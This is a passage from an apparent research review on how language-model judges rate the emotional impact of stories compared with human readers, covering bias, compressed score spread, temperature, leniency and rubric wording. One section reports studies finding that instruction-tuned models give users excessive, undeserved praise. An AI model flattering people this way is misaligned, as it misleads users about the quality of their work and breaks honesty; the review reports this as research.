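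Disagreement of this kind largely averages out in the signed bias. Students who rate everything high could distort it more. A typical reader's arousal scores differed from the other readers' mean by 1.17 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 if the differences follow a bell curve. Even if all of this variation came from such habits, the average of 81 readers would have a standard error of about 1.5/√81, or 0.16, and somewhat more because some students rated only one excerpt and others ten. The bias of −0.44 is more than twice that, so the mix of students probably doesn't explain it.

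This calculation doesn't account for variation between runs of the model, since there was only one run, or for any bias that students at one university share. LitArc-Bench also has no criteria such as coherence or complexity, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6-sol underestimates emotion in particular or scores everything low.

### Suspense stories and stand-up comedy

A second recent model also appears to score human writing lower than readers do, in this case on empathy. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) developed a way to make generated stories follow the ups and downs of reader response found in human ones. To check quality, they had Claude Opus 5 and human raters score story continuations that followed a shared opening. Both used the six HANNA criteria, and the model received the descriptions of the scale points as well as the short definitions.

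| Criterion | Suspense, model | Suspense, readers | Comedy, model | Comedy, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.60 | 4.12 |
| Coherence | 4.16 | 4.58 | 3.41 | 3.71 |
| Empathy | 3.03 | 4.17 | 2.43 | 2.75 |
| Surprise | 2.70 | 3.52 | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Engagement | 2.97 | 3.79 | 2.82 | 2.75 |
| Complexity | 2.50 | 3.27 | 1.98 | 2.67 |

The table shows scores for the human-written continuations. For suspense, the model's empathy score is 1.14 points below the readers', the largest difference in the table. Taken at face value, this would reverse the HANNA result and make emotion the quality that a model underrates most.

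However, the two sets of scores come from different texts. Claude Opus 5 scored the full test collections of 220 suspense stories and 514 stand-up comedy clips, while readers scored eight texts of each kind, with three people per text. Li and colleagues had chosen these texts for an earlier task so that another model's predictions of suspense or humour would cover as much of the scale as possible. If the chosen texts were more involving than the collections as a whole, readers would have scored them higher than the model scored the collections, even if model and readers agreed about every text.

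The difference of 1.14 points is therefore not a signed bias. To calculate one, Li and colleagues would need only the model's scores for the same eight stories. The result would be unusually informative because the wording and scale already match, and the other five criteria are available for comparison.

In a separate part of the work, ten people rated how suspenseful a story was at each step, and GPT-5.4-mini predicted their ratings. With both on a scale from 0 to 100, the predictions differed from the human ratings by more than 20 points at about 40% of the 134 steps in the suspense sample. The paper doesn't report how often the model's predictions were too high and how often they were too low.

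### Why the results conflict

The studies that found positive and negative biases differ in almost every respect.

| | HANNA | Vignettes | LitArc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Beluga-13B, Mistral-7B | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and others | GPT-5.6-sol |
| Texts | 96 stories from an online writing forum | 11 vignettes designed to produce an emotion | 39 literary excerpts |
| Language | English | English | Chinese |
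| What the score describes | understanding of characters' emotions | intensity of a named emotion | calm or activation |
| Ratings per text | once | once | after each of seven segments |
| Human raters | three online workers per story | 106 people recruited online | 5 to 17 students per excerpt |
| Bias as a share of the scale | +5% and +12% | positive, size unknown | −6% for arousal |

The evidence that older models overestimated emotion and newer ones have stopped is weak. ChatGPT, in a version from the GPT-3.5 series, gave HANNA's full collection of stories an average of about 1.5 over the six criteria, while readers gave them an average of 2.55. If the studies are taken together, GPT-3.5 scored too low, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 too high, and GPT-5.6-sol too low again. This pattern is better evidence that the tasks differed than that OpenAI's models steadily improved.

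The wording of the question explains more. Beluga and Mistral rated how well a reader would understand the characters' emotions, which depends largely on expressed emotion, and they gave high ratings. GPT-5.6-sol rated evoked valence, arousal and dominance, and it gave low ratings. Claude Opus 5, whose instructions reserved high marks for stories that involve the reader, also gave modest ratings. The vignettes fit this explanation less well, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were asked to predict people's emotional reactions and still overestimated them. But when someone has written a text specifically to produce despair, the intended emotion is obvious, and a model may rate how clearly the text signals despair instead of how much despair people feel. An experiment could test this by asking one model to rate the same stories for both expressed and evoked emotion.

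Genre could matter for a similar reason. A 150-word vignette has room for one emotion and can show it openly, while a literary excerpt may describe a horrifying disaster in a flat voice. If models rely on the emotion displayed in the text, they would overestimate how much the vignette moves readers and underestimate the effect of the excerpt. The timing of the ratings could add to the difference, since LitArc-Bench includes early segments in its average, when little has happened yet, while HANNA's readers gave one score after the ending.

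The limits of the rating scales are an unlikely cause. Readers' average scores were 3.22 out of 5 for empathy in HANNA and between 5 and 6 out of 9 for arousal in LitArc-Bench, which leaves plenty of room for a model to rate stories too high or too low.

The choice of readers can change the result even when the model and the stories stay the same. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), experts rated human-written stories 1.25 points higher than AI-written ones on a five-point scale. Non-experts preferred the AI-written stories by 1.19 points, and model raters preferred them by 1.85. The models' preference differed from the non-experts' by 0.66 points and from the experts' by 3.10. These ratings were of stories in general rather than emotion, but emotional scores could also depend on who the readers are. Neither HANNA's online workers nor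 the students in Beijing were professional critics.

Language may matter more for arousal than for valence. *IDEST*, a database of 250 short first-person stories, contains ratings of stories in Finnish, French, German, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish and of their English translations. The valence ratings of the two versions were very similar, but the arousal ratings correlated only modestly. Both the words and the readers differed between versions, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The correlation also reflects only how stories scored relative to one another, so average arousal could have been the same in both languages. Still, a model that perfectly predicted one group of readers' arousal ratings would have matched the other group's only modestly.

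## Do model scores vary less than readers' scores?

When one model scores the same text repeatedly, its scores vary much less than different people's scores do. Studies of words, pictures, sentences and survey questions have found this, though almost none used stories. Whether a model's scores also vary less from one text to the next depends on the model and the question. Llama-3.3-70B, the judge that Tutone and colleagues used, understated the differences between stories on most of their criteria, but in another experiment it exaggerated the differences between sentences.

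### Three kinds of variation

Scores can vary between stories, between readers of the same story, and between repeated runs of one model on the same story. The spread ratio is meant to compare only variation between stories. In this invented example, three readers score three stories, and a model scores each story three times.

| | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' scores | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
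| Model's scores | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |

The readers' means and the model's means are both 2, 3 and 4, so the spread ratio is 1. Pooling all nine scores on each side gives a standard deviation of 1.22 for the readers and 0.87 for the model, but only because the readers disagree with each other. A researcher who compared the pooled figures might conclude that the model compresses its scores by about 30%.

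Averaging removes part of that disagreement. Suppose readers judge a story independently and their scores have a variance of σ² (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The sum of k readers' scores then has a variance of kσ². The mean is that sum divided by k, which divides the variance by k²:

> variance of the mean of k readers = kσ² / k² = σ² / k

If each story has its own panel, the panels' means differ partly because the stories differ and partly because of the disagreement that averaging has left behind:

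> variance of panel means = variance between stories + (variance between readers / k)

Suppose the variance in scores is 0.5 between stories and 1.2 between readers, and a model gives every story exactly the score that a very large panel of readers would.

| Readers per story | Standard deviation of panel means | Model's standard deviation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
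| 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Very many | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The model's scores are perfect in every row, yet they seem compressed by almost half when compared with single readers' scores. Running the model more often would not help, because it gives the same scores every time.

Averaging readers' ratings increased agreement in LitArc-Bench. The typical correlation between one reader's arousal ratings and the mean of the other readers' was 0.27. When Su and colleagues split each panel at random, the typical correlation between the means of the two halves was 0.41. For valence, the figures were 0.52 and 0.60.

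### Twenty runs and twenty people

*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compares variation between model runs with variation between people. The researchers used words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated for valence and arousal. People had also rated the words for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust. The researchers ran each of five models twenty times at a temperature of 1.0 (a setting that controls how random a model's replies are) and treated each run as a participant.

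GPT-4o's average ratings of the words correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for the five named emotions, 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. But the ratings varied much less across the twenty runs than across people, with lower standard deviations for individual items for every model, collection and rating scale.

The prompt asked the models to use the full range of the scale. This could have spread out the scores for different words, but it was unlikely to make a model's scores for the same word vary between runs. The results therefore do not show that models compress the differences between items. The high correlations do not show whether they do, because correlation does not measure how spread out the scores are.

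In Brousse and Radpour (2026), *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, a model's ratings varied more than people's between two kinds of sentence but less within one kind. The researchers asked 108 people and Llama-3.3-70B to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading sentences like "Even Mike can bake a cake" or "Only Mike can bake a cake". People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", a gap of 2.2 points, while the model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00, a gap of 3.6. The model gave every "only" sentence a 5 in all twenty runs, whereas people disagreed about those sentences.

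Agreement between a model's scores is also a poor guide to their reliability. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI essay raters using a coefficient that is 1 when average scores reflect only lasting differences between writers. With two raters and two tasks, the coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the AI raters.

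### Do models and people disagree about the same texts?

A model's responses could vary less than people's overall but still vary most on the texts people disagree about. That variation would at least show which texts are contentious. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 640,000 responses from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

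Half of the models' responses were to 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, for which three to five people had labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". The other half were to 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, Buechel and Hahn's collection. Each model responded to each text 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.

For the Reddit comments, the researchers measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy, calculated from the share p of answers that each emotion received:

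> entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 if all the answers name the same emotion, 1 if they are split evenly between two emotions, and about 1.58 if they are split evenly among three. The correlation between the models' entropy and people's was only 0.20 to 0.24.

The choice of comments should have made a connection easier to find. All the labels agreed on a quarter of the comments, and no two people shared a label on another quarter, although such comments made up only 13.6% and 6.3% of the full collection. But three to five people give only a rough estimate of disagreement, so even an ideal model would have scored well below 1. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on labelled GoEmotions comments, reached 0.47 against the same human labels. That score is inflated if its training data included some of the 2,000 comments.

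The models' entropy reflects both how much their replies varied between runs and how many emotions they named in each reply, because the prompt let them name several at once. A model that answered "anger and annoyance" on all 40 runs would have an entropy of 1, and so would a model that answered "anger" on half the runs and "annoyance" on the other half. This may be why GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was already 0.22 at a temperature of 0, where its runs should hardly have differed.

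### Too much disapproval

Inoshita and colleagues also compared how often models and people chose each label. A positive figure means that the model chose it more often.

| Label | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | +0.182 | +0.156 | +0.270 | +0.020 |
| Annoyance | +0.097 | +0.105 | +0.010 | +0.040 |
| Anger | +0.072 | +0.044 | +0.132 | +0.019 |
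| Neutral | −0.122 | −0.038 | −0.143 | +0.161 |

According to the main text of the paper, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and Llama over-predicted both disapproval and annoyance. The paper's detailed figures match this for disapproval, but they show that Llama barely over-predicted annoyance and instead over-predicted anger and disgust.

Part of the excess may come from the way the researchers counted. If they had scaled both the models' shares and people's shares to add up to 1, the differences over all 28 labels would add up to zero, but they add up to about +0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and +1.0 for Llama. Either these models named more emotions per comment than people did, or the researchers scaled only the human figures. Neither possibility explains why disapproval rose so much more than most other labels.

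The models' labels matched people's most closely for emotions with obvious vocabulary. The correlation between a model's labels and people's was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but at most 0.18 for realization. "Thanks" is easy to spot in a Reddit comment, but a literary story can be full of gratitude without using the word.

### Smaller errors from a narrower range

The models rated the EmoBank sentences from 1 to 5 for valence, arousal and dominance. The prompt asked how the text makes a reader feel, so this task is closer to rating evoked emotion than labelling the Reddit comments was.

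| Model | Average error | Correlation, valence | Correlation, arousal | Correlation, dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Qwen had the smallest average error and the weakest correlations. Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of its ratings, which stayed close to the midpoint. Their standard deviations on the three scales were 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the human ratings. Inoshita and colleagues do not specify which kind of variation these figures measure, but their explanation makes sense only if the figures describe differences between sentences. Qwen's spread ratio would then be roughly a half.

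A narrow range reduces errors because a model that is often wrong misses by less when its scores stay near the average. For a model with no bias and a correlation of r with readers, the squared error is smallest when the spread ratio equals r. Qwen's correlation for valence was 0.49, so its narrow range was close to ideal for keeping errors small. The same narrow range would be a poor choice for someone who wanted to find the most upsetting sentences by accepting only extreme scores.

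### Three corrections after the fact

Inoshita and colleagues then tried to bring the models' labels for the Reddit comments closer to people's without changing the models. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the model's and people's shares of each label are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. They learned each correction from four fifths of the comments and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested it on every comment.

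- Temperature scaling makes all the shares more even or more uneven by one learned amount. It changes the finished results, unlike sampling temperature, which changes how a model produces its replies.
- Bias correction subtracts the model's average excess for each label, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.
- Isotonic regression learns a new value for each predicted share, with the restriction that a higher prediction can never become a lower one.

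| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression worked best for three models, reducing the gap by 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude and by 14% for Llama, but it improved the match on only 62–64% of the comments. For Qwen, isotonic regression widened the gap by 4% and bias correction widened it by 7.5%.

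Qwen's result shows that correcting an average error can make individual predictions worse. Its neutral share was too high by 0.161 on average. If both people and Qwen labeled a comment purely neutral, bias correction subtracts about 0.16 from the neutral share and adds a little to every emotion that Qwen usually underestimates, so the prediction no longer matches people's labels. Qwen's uncorrected predictions were closer to people's labels than the other three models' corrected ones. RoBERTa's were closer still, at 0.299.

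### Consistent scores that are too low

In Vera Pichardo (2026), *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, a model's errors were consistent, but its ratings tended to be too low. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5, and then rated them. For comparison, a second program matched each answer to the most similar of five sample statements, one for each rating.

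Claude's errors had a variance of 0.21, about a quarter of the comparison method's 0.87. On average, Claude rated the answers 0.23 points too low, while the comparison method rated them 0.08 points too high. GPT-4o's errors on the same answers were similar, with a variance of 0.23 and ratings that averaged 0.15 points too low.

The figures behind what Vera Pichardo calls "variance compression" describe errors rather than scores. A model that returned every intended rating exactly would have an error variance of zero, even though its scores would cover the whole scale. Claude's errors varied less largely because it was more accurate. It matched the intended rating 73% of the time and never missed by more than a point, while the comparison method matched it 50% of the time. That method is a program, not a group of people, so the study also cannot show that models vary less than readers.

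It does show that a model can rate consistently without rating generously. The same tendency appeared when Claude rated 69 human-written answers. Eight of its nine errors were too low, although a single researcher had decided the correct ratings.

Narrow spread and inflation are separate faults in story scores too. In the earlier example, where readers' means for three stories were 2, 3 and 4, Model 2 had a spread ratio of 0.5 and a signed bias of +1.5. A model that gave the same stories 2.3, 2.8 and 3.3 would have the same spread ratio but a bias of −0.2. Rescaling could restore the spread of either model's scores without changing its bias. The two faults tend to appear together near the top of the scale, where a ceiling effect leaves inflated scores little room to differ.

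### Why a higher temperature does not imitate readers

Raising the temperature seems an obvious remedy when repeated runs give scores that are too similar. Before a model writes a score, it calculates a probability for each possible score. At temperature T, the software running the model raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws a score at random using these probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even.

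Raising the temperature barely changes a model's ratings if nearly all the probability is on one score. For example, suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a story a 4 with a probability of 99.98%, and a 3 or a 5 with 0.01% each. At a temperature of 2, the probability of a 4 is still 98%. Brousse and Radpour explain their result this way, and when they varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of their sentences, the ratings hardly changed.

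Other models respond more to temperature. In Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations*, models were given a word and replied with one they associated with it. At a temperature of 2, the measure of variety averaged 33.8 for Mistral, 27.5 for Llama and only 2.6 for Qwen, against 38.4 for a sample of 100 people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) also found that a higher temperature brought the spread of a model's answers closer to people's in an inventory-ordering experiment.

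But a model's scores can vary by the right amount on average and still vary too much on some texts and too little on others. In Inoshita and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought all four models' labels closer to people's overall. Yet even at temperature 1, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was only about 0.2, and for GPT-5.4-mini it was no higher than at temperature 0.

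Readers' differences also persist from one story to the next. Someone who dislikes sentimental endings will mark down every story that has one, and someone who has just lost a parent may be moved by every funeral. Separate runs of a model don't differ in this way, so a run that gives one story a low score is no more likely to give the next one a low score. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured how answers to one questionnaire relate to answers to another. Raising the temperature above the default moved this relationship further from the human pattern in all three models tested.

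Giving each run a persona adds lasting differences between runs, but the persona's attributes predict those differences too well. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 artificial respondents, each from the attributes of one real person in a European survey. Those attributes explained 19% of the variance in the real people's answers to 15 attitude questions. In the artificial respondents' answers, they accounted for variance equal to 47% of the total human variance with GPT-5-mini and 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Repeated runs added variation equal to only 12% of the human variance that the attributes left unexplained. A "grieving reader" persona could likewise react to every funeral as grieving readers do on average, while real grieving readers differ from one another.

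Using several different models is a more promising way to find texts that divide readers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models on texts that people had sorted into categories, and the models disagreed much more on the texts people had disagreed about. These were classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to ratings of how moving a story is.

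Repeated runs still help remove a model's own noise. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the consensus of three runs matched human judgements better than a single run did on average. The gains can shrink quickly, though. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the sources of error in an average score for the safety of chatbots' replies. Going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating every request eight times would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

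## Why do models give generous scores, and can the prompt prevent it?

No experiment has yet established why some models score human-written stories too generously. If models learned leniency from human reviews, or from training that rewards encouraging answers, their scores should be too high on every criterion. If they confuse the emotion a story expresses with the emotion it evokes in readers, only their emotion scores should be wrong. A badly worded rubric could cause either pattern. Changing the prompt often helps a model tell texts apart, but no change researchers have tested reliably brings its scores to the level of readers' scores.

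### Leniency like that of human raters

Managers who rate their staff on a five-point scale give most of them a 3 or a 4 and rarely give a 1 or a 2. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested whether a language model does the same. They gave GPT-5-mini the name and company of each S&P 500 chief executive and asked it to rate their 2024 performance from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). The model gave about 60% of them a 3 and hardly ever gave a 1 or a 2.

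Perhaps few S&P 500 chief executives are unsatisfactory, so the researchers changed the scale to make 5 mean the best fifth of them and 1 the worst fifth. A model that followed this instruction would have used every score equally often, with a mean of 3. GPT-5-mini put only 0.2% of the executives in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next one up, and its mean score rose from 3.41 to 3.57.

In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote applications for three entry-level jobs, each at a randomly chosen quality level from 1 to 5. A separate run of the model, which was not given the intended levels, then rated them. When it rated them one at a time with the ordinary labels, it mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3 and the next worst a 3 or a 4, but it was more accurate about the good ones. This leniency also narrows the spread of scores, because it raises weak texts more than strong ones. Rating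 a story is more like rating a job application than rating a chief executive, because the model has the whole text. But neither experiment included human raters, so neither shows whether the model rates higher or lower than people would, or by how much.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models pick up leniency from their training texts, because people tend to write positively about performance. They did not test this, but their third experiment does rule out one human motive for GPT-5-mini, which is wanting to raise a worker's bonus. People had rated workers who typed out text from hard-to-read images, after seeing one of each worker's ten pages. These raters gave about 9.7 points more out of 100 when the rating determined the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini's ratings were the same with or without a bonus.

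GPT-5-mini also showed no leniency in this experiment, where the prompt included the average and standard deviation of all the workers' results. Models may therefore be generous mainly when they have no standard to compare a text with, as is usual when they rate stories.

### How general is the leniency?

A generally lenient model should overrate every quality, as Llama-3.3-70B did on all 11 of Tutone and colleagues' criteria. The same model was one of the more lenient judges of chatbot answers in *CyclicJudge* (2026), which compared judges with each other. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Gemma-4-31B gave higher average scores than four other judges on all five criteria. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) provides some evidence from a comparison with human raters, who were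 less lenient than the model.

Language models don't always score generously, and one model's leniency can change with the task. In *CyclicJudge*, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one set of tasks and among the harshest on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which models scored essays lower than people did.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing a model with a newer version from the same family shifted the scores by up to 133 points, so a researcher who finds one model generous can't assume its successor will be.

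General leniency also cannot explain the HANNA results, where Beluga and Mistral overrated empathy but underrated most other criteria.

### Expressed emotion in place of evoked emotion

A model that rates the emotion a text expresses instead of what readers feel would overrate texts like the Martin passage and underrate restrained ones. Its average bias on emotional criteria would depend on how many of each the collection contained.

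Models have had more opportunity to learn what emotion a text expresses than what its readers feel. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) reports that most emotion-labeled text datasets record what the author expressed, and Su and colleagues note that computational research on literature has mainly described the emotion represented in the text.

Some prompts also ask the model to rate the emotion a text expresses. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a model rated the "emotional intensity" of texts from 1 to 7, and the description of a 7 mentioned hyperbole, capital letters and exclamations. The Martin passage would deserve a 6 or a 7 on that scale. The scale suited a study of how texts change, but if it were used to predict readers' feelings, the prompt itself would inflate the ratings.

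A prompt can even mix the two tasks of rating a reader's feelings and rating the text itself. Inoshita and colleagues told models to rate how each EmoBank sentence makes a reader feel, but in the message containing the sentence, they told them to "rate the emotional content of this text".

The same researchers also measured how much models depend on emotional vocabulary. For each of the 28 emotion labels in their Reddit experiment, they scored how obvious the emotion was from the wording. The score combined how close the label was in meaning to the comments that carried it and how many of those comments contained a word that a dictionary links to the emotion. Models agreed with people more when the emotion was more obvious, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across the labels. But the prompt asked which emotions the text expressed, so models could rely on the wording without misreading the question.

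No one seems to have published a test that asks one model how strongly the narrator feels and how strongly a reader feels about the same stories. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) comes fairly close. Its prompts gave the model a role and asked how intense the emotion in a short narrative was for the person who lived through it. The researchers varied the roles and also changed "I felt sad" to "The person felt sad". But they were studying empathy between social groups, not the difference between narrators' and readers' feelings, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

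### Training that rewards encouraging answers

A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. If people prefer encouragement, the tuned model may learn to rate whatever it reads generously, including on criteria unrelated to emotion.

Tuned models overpraise their users. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) judged whether the praise in 1,000 replies was deserved, given the quality of what the user had written and the ability expected of that user. They found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies about moral reasoning but in none of its replies to economics questions. Judging a story is more like the moral reasoning tasks, because neither has an answer key.

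Vennemeyer and colleagues also developed an automatic measure of excessive praise and found that adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%. Deserved praise was nearly 200 times higher in the most deserving tenth of exchanges than in the least deserving tenth, but GPT-5.4's actual praise was only about four times higher. A rater who behaved like this would give inflated scores with a narrow spread.

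However, a model that scores a stranger's story has no author to please. The researchers also did not test base models, so their results cannot show that tuning causes the praise.

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models as raters in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*. They had four pairs of small models (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2) score translations, grammar corrections and word difficulty on a scale from 0 to 9. The base models' scores varied widely, while the tuned models' scores clustered around 8, even on sets of translations where the human scores were distributed quite differently.

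This looks like inflation, but the paper does not report how far the models' mean scores were from the human means. It measures how much the scores pile up using *kurtosis*, which is high when most scores lie close together and a few lie far away. After tuning, kurtosis was higher in all 12 comparisons for grammar corrections but in only 15 of 28 for translations, so the effect is less general than the paper suggests.

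Some of the variety in the base models' scores was also noise. Tuning improved the correlation with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, and all four exceptions involved Gemma. Tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions, so comparing base and tuned models cannot separate the effect of rewarding agreeable answers from the effect of understanding the task.

Tuning can even remove leniency. The base model in *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) was slightly more willing to believe claims by people with low-status jobs, and this leniency disappeared from its verdicts after tuning. That study tested judgments of truth rather than writing quality, so the idea that training models to be encouraging inflates their story scores is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing the signed biases of a model's base and tuned versions on stories that readers have already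 rated.

### The range of the scale

The scale itself might also lead a model to use some numbers too often. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They took 25 items from each of six collections, which covered sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. Twelve graduate students and six models scored all 150 items on every scale. Raters could use fractions, so they could make equally fine distinctions on every scale.

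The researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores for each item and measured agreement with an intraclass correlation. Unlike the version Kurry and colleagues used, this correlation falls if the models consistently score higher or lower than people.

| Scale | Agreement between models and people | Average error as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
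| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and in four of the six collections. The 0–10 scale did best for chatbot answers and the 0–100 scale for sentence similarity.

Going from the worst scale to the best reduced the average error by only 1.1% of the scale, or about 0.05 points out of 5. Llama's average bias in Tutone and colleagues' experiment was much larger, at 1.34 points on a scale from 1 to 5, a third of the range. The six collections contained no stories or emotion ratings, and Li and colleagues do not report whether the models rated too high or too low. But if story ratings behave at all similarly, changing the range will not remove a bias as large as Llama's.

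### Describing the criterion and the scale points

The wording of the rubric probably matters more than its range. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), a GPT judge gave lower scores with a detailed rubric than with a minimal prompt. The average for one model's answers to science questions fell from 5.22 to 4.62, and the scores on two other sets of questions fell by 0.44 and 0.98. The comparison did not include human scores, so it doesn't show whether the lower scores were more accurate.

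Changing a rubric's wording or order can also change scores, even when its meaning stays the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that listing the scale points in descending order changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores on one benchmark. When Sunkavalli paraphrased an essay rubric, the models' order from strictest to most lenient changed considerably in English (rank correlation 0.56) but much less in Portuguese (0.89).

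Describing the criterion in the prompt can improve ranking. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) asked models to score four answers to each of 1,753 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. A model succeeded if it gave the best answer a higher score than the other three. Adding one sentence about what mattered for that type of question raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 71.7% to 74.7%. This success rate measures only ranking, so the scores could still all be too high.

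For emotion, the description of each score should refer to what readers feel. A prompt could ask how moved most readers would say they were, and describe a 5 as "most readers would say the story moved them deeply" instead of "the story contains intense emotion". The model would then be answering the same question as the readers, although this might not remove the bias.

Asking about each criterion in a separate request can also help. Raters often let their overall impression of a text influence every score, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. Sunkavalli halved this effect by using separate requests. A smaller halo effect makes it easier to see whether a model overrates emotion in particular, but a separate request can still return an inflated score, as it did in Tutone and colleagues' experiment.

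### Scored examples

A prompt can include another text with its score, to show what a 3 or a 5 looks like. When Lail and Markham tried this, GPT-5.4's success rate rose by one or two percentage points. An example of a poor answer worked slightly better than an example of a good one (73.8% against 72.4%). An example from a different type of question worked just as well as one from the same type.

Averaging eight runs removed the benefit of including an example. The success rate was 81.5% without an example and within 0.2 points of that with one. The example seems to have made the model's scores more consistent, which averaging does anyway.

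The experiment could not have shown whether examples reduce inflation relative to human readers' scores, because the example's score came from GPT-5.4 itself. If that score was inflated, the example would teach the model to keep inflating. Stories scored by readers would be better examples, and they should include some that readers found unmoving. Otherwise the model could learn to give every story a 4.

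### Several texts at once

Rilke and Sliwka also had GPT-5-mini rate chief executives and job applications in groups of three or five. The table shows the model's mean scores, calculated from their regressions, with an assumed average intended quality of 3 for the applications.

| | One at a time | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, ordinary labels | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
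| Chief executives, fifths | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Job applications, ordinary labels | 3.71 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Job applications, fifths | 3.68 | 3.58 | 3.19 |

Rating in groups spread the scores out in both experiments, but it raised the executives' scores overall and lowered the applicants' scores. Rilke and Sliwka attribute this difference to where the scores started. The executives' ratings had bunched in the middle, and comparison mostly moved them up. The applicants' ratings had bunched near the top, so comparison moved the weak ones down.

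Groups of five worked best for the applications. When the scale was divided into fifths, the model gave each score to about 20% of the applications, close to the distribution it was told to produce. With the ordinary labels, the average distance between rating and intended quality fell from 0.75 to 0.51 points. But the same method placed only 0.8% of chief executives in the bottom fifth.

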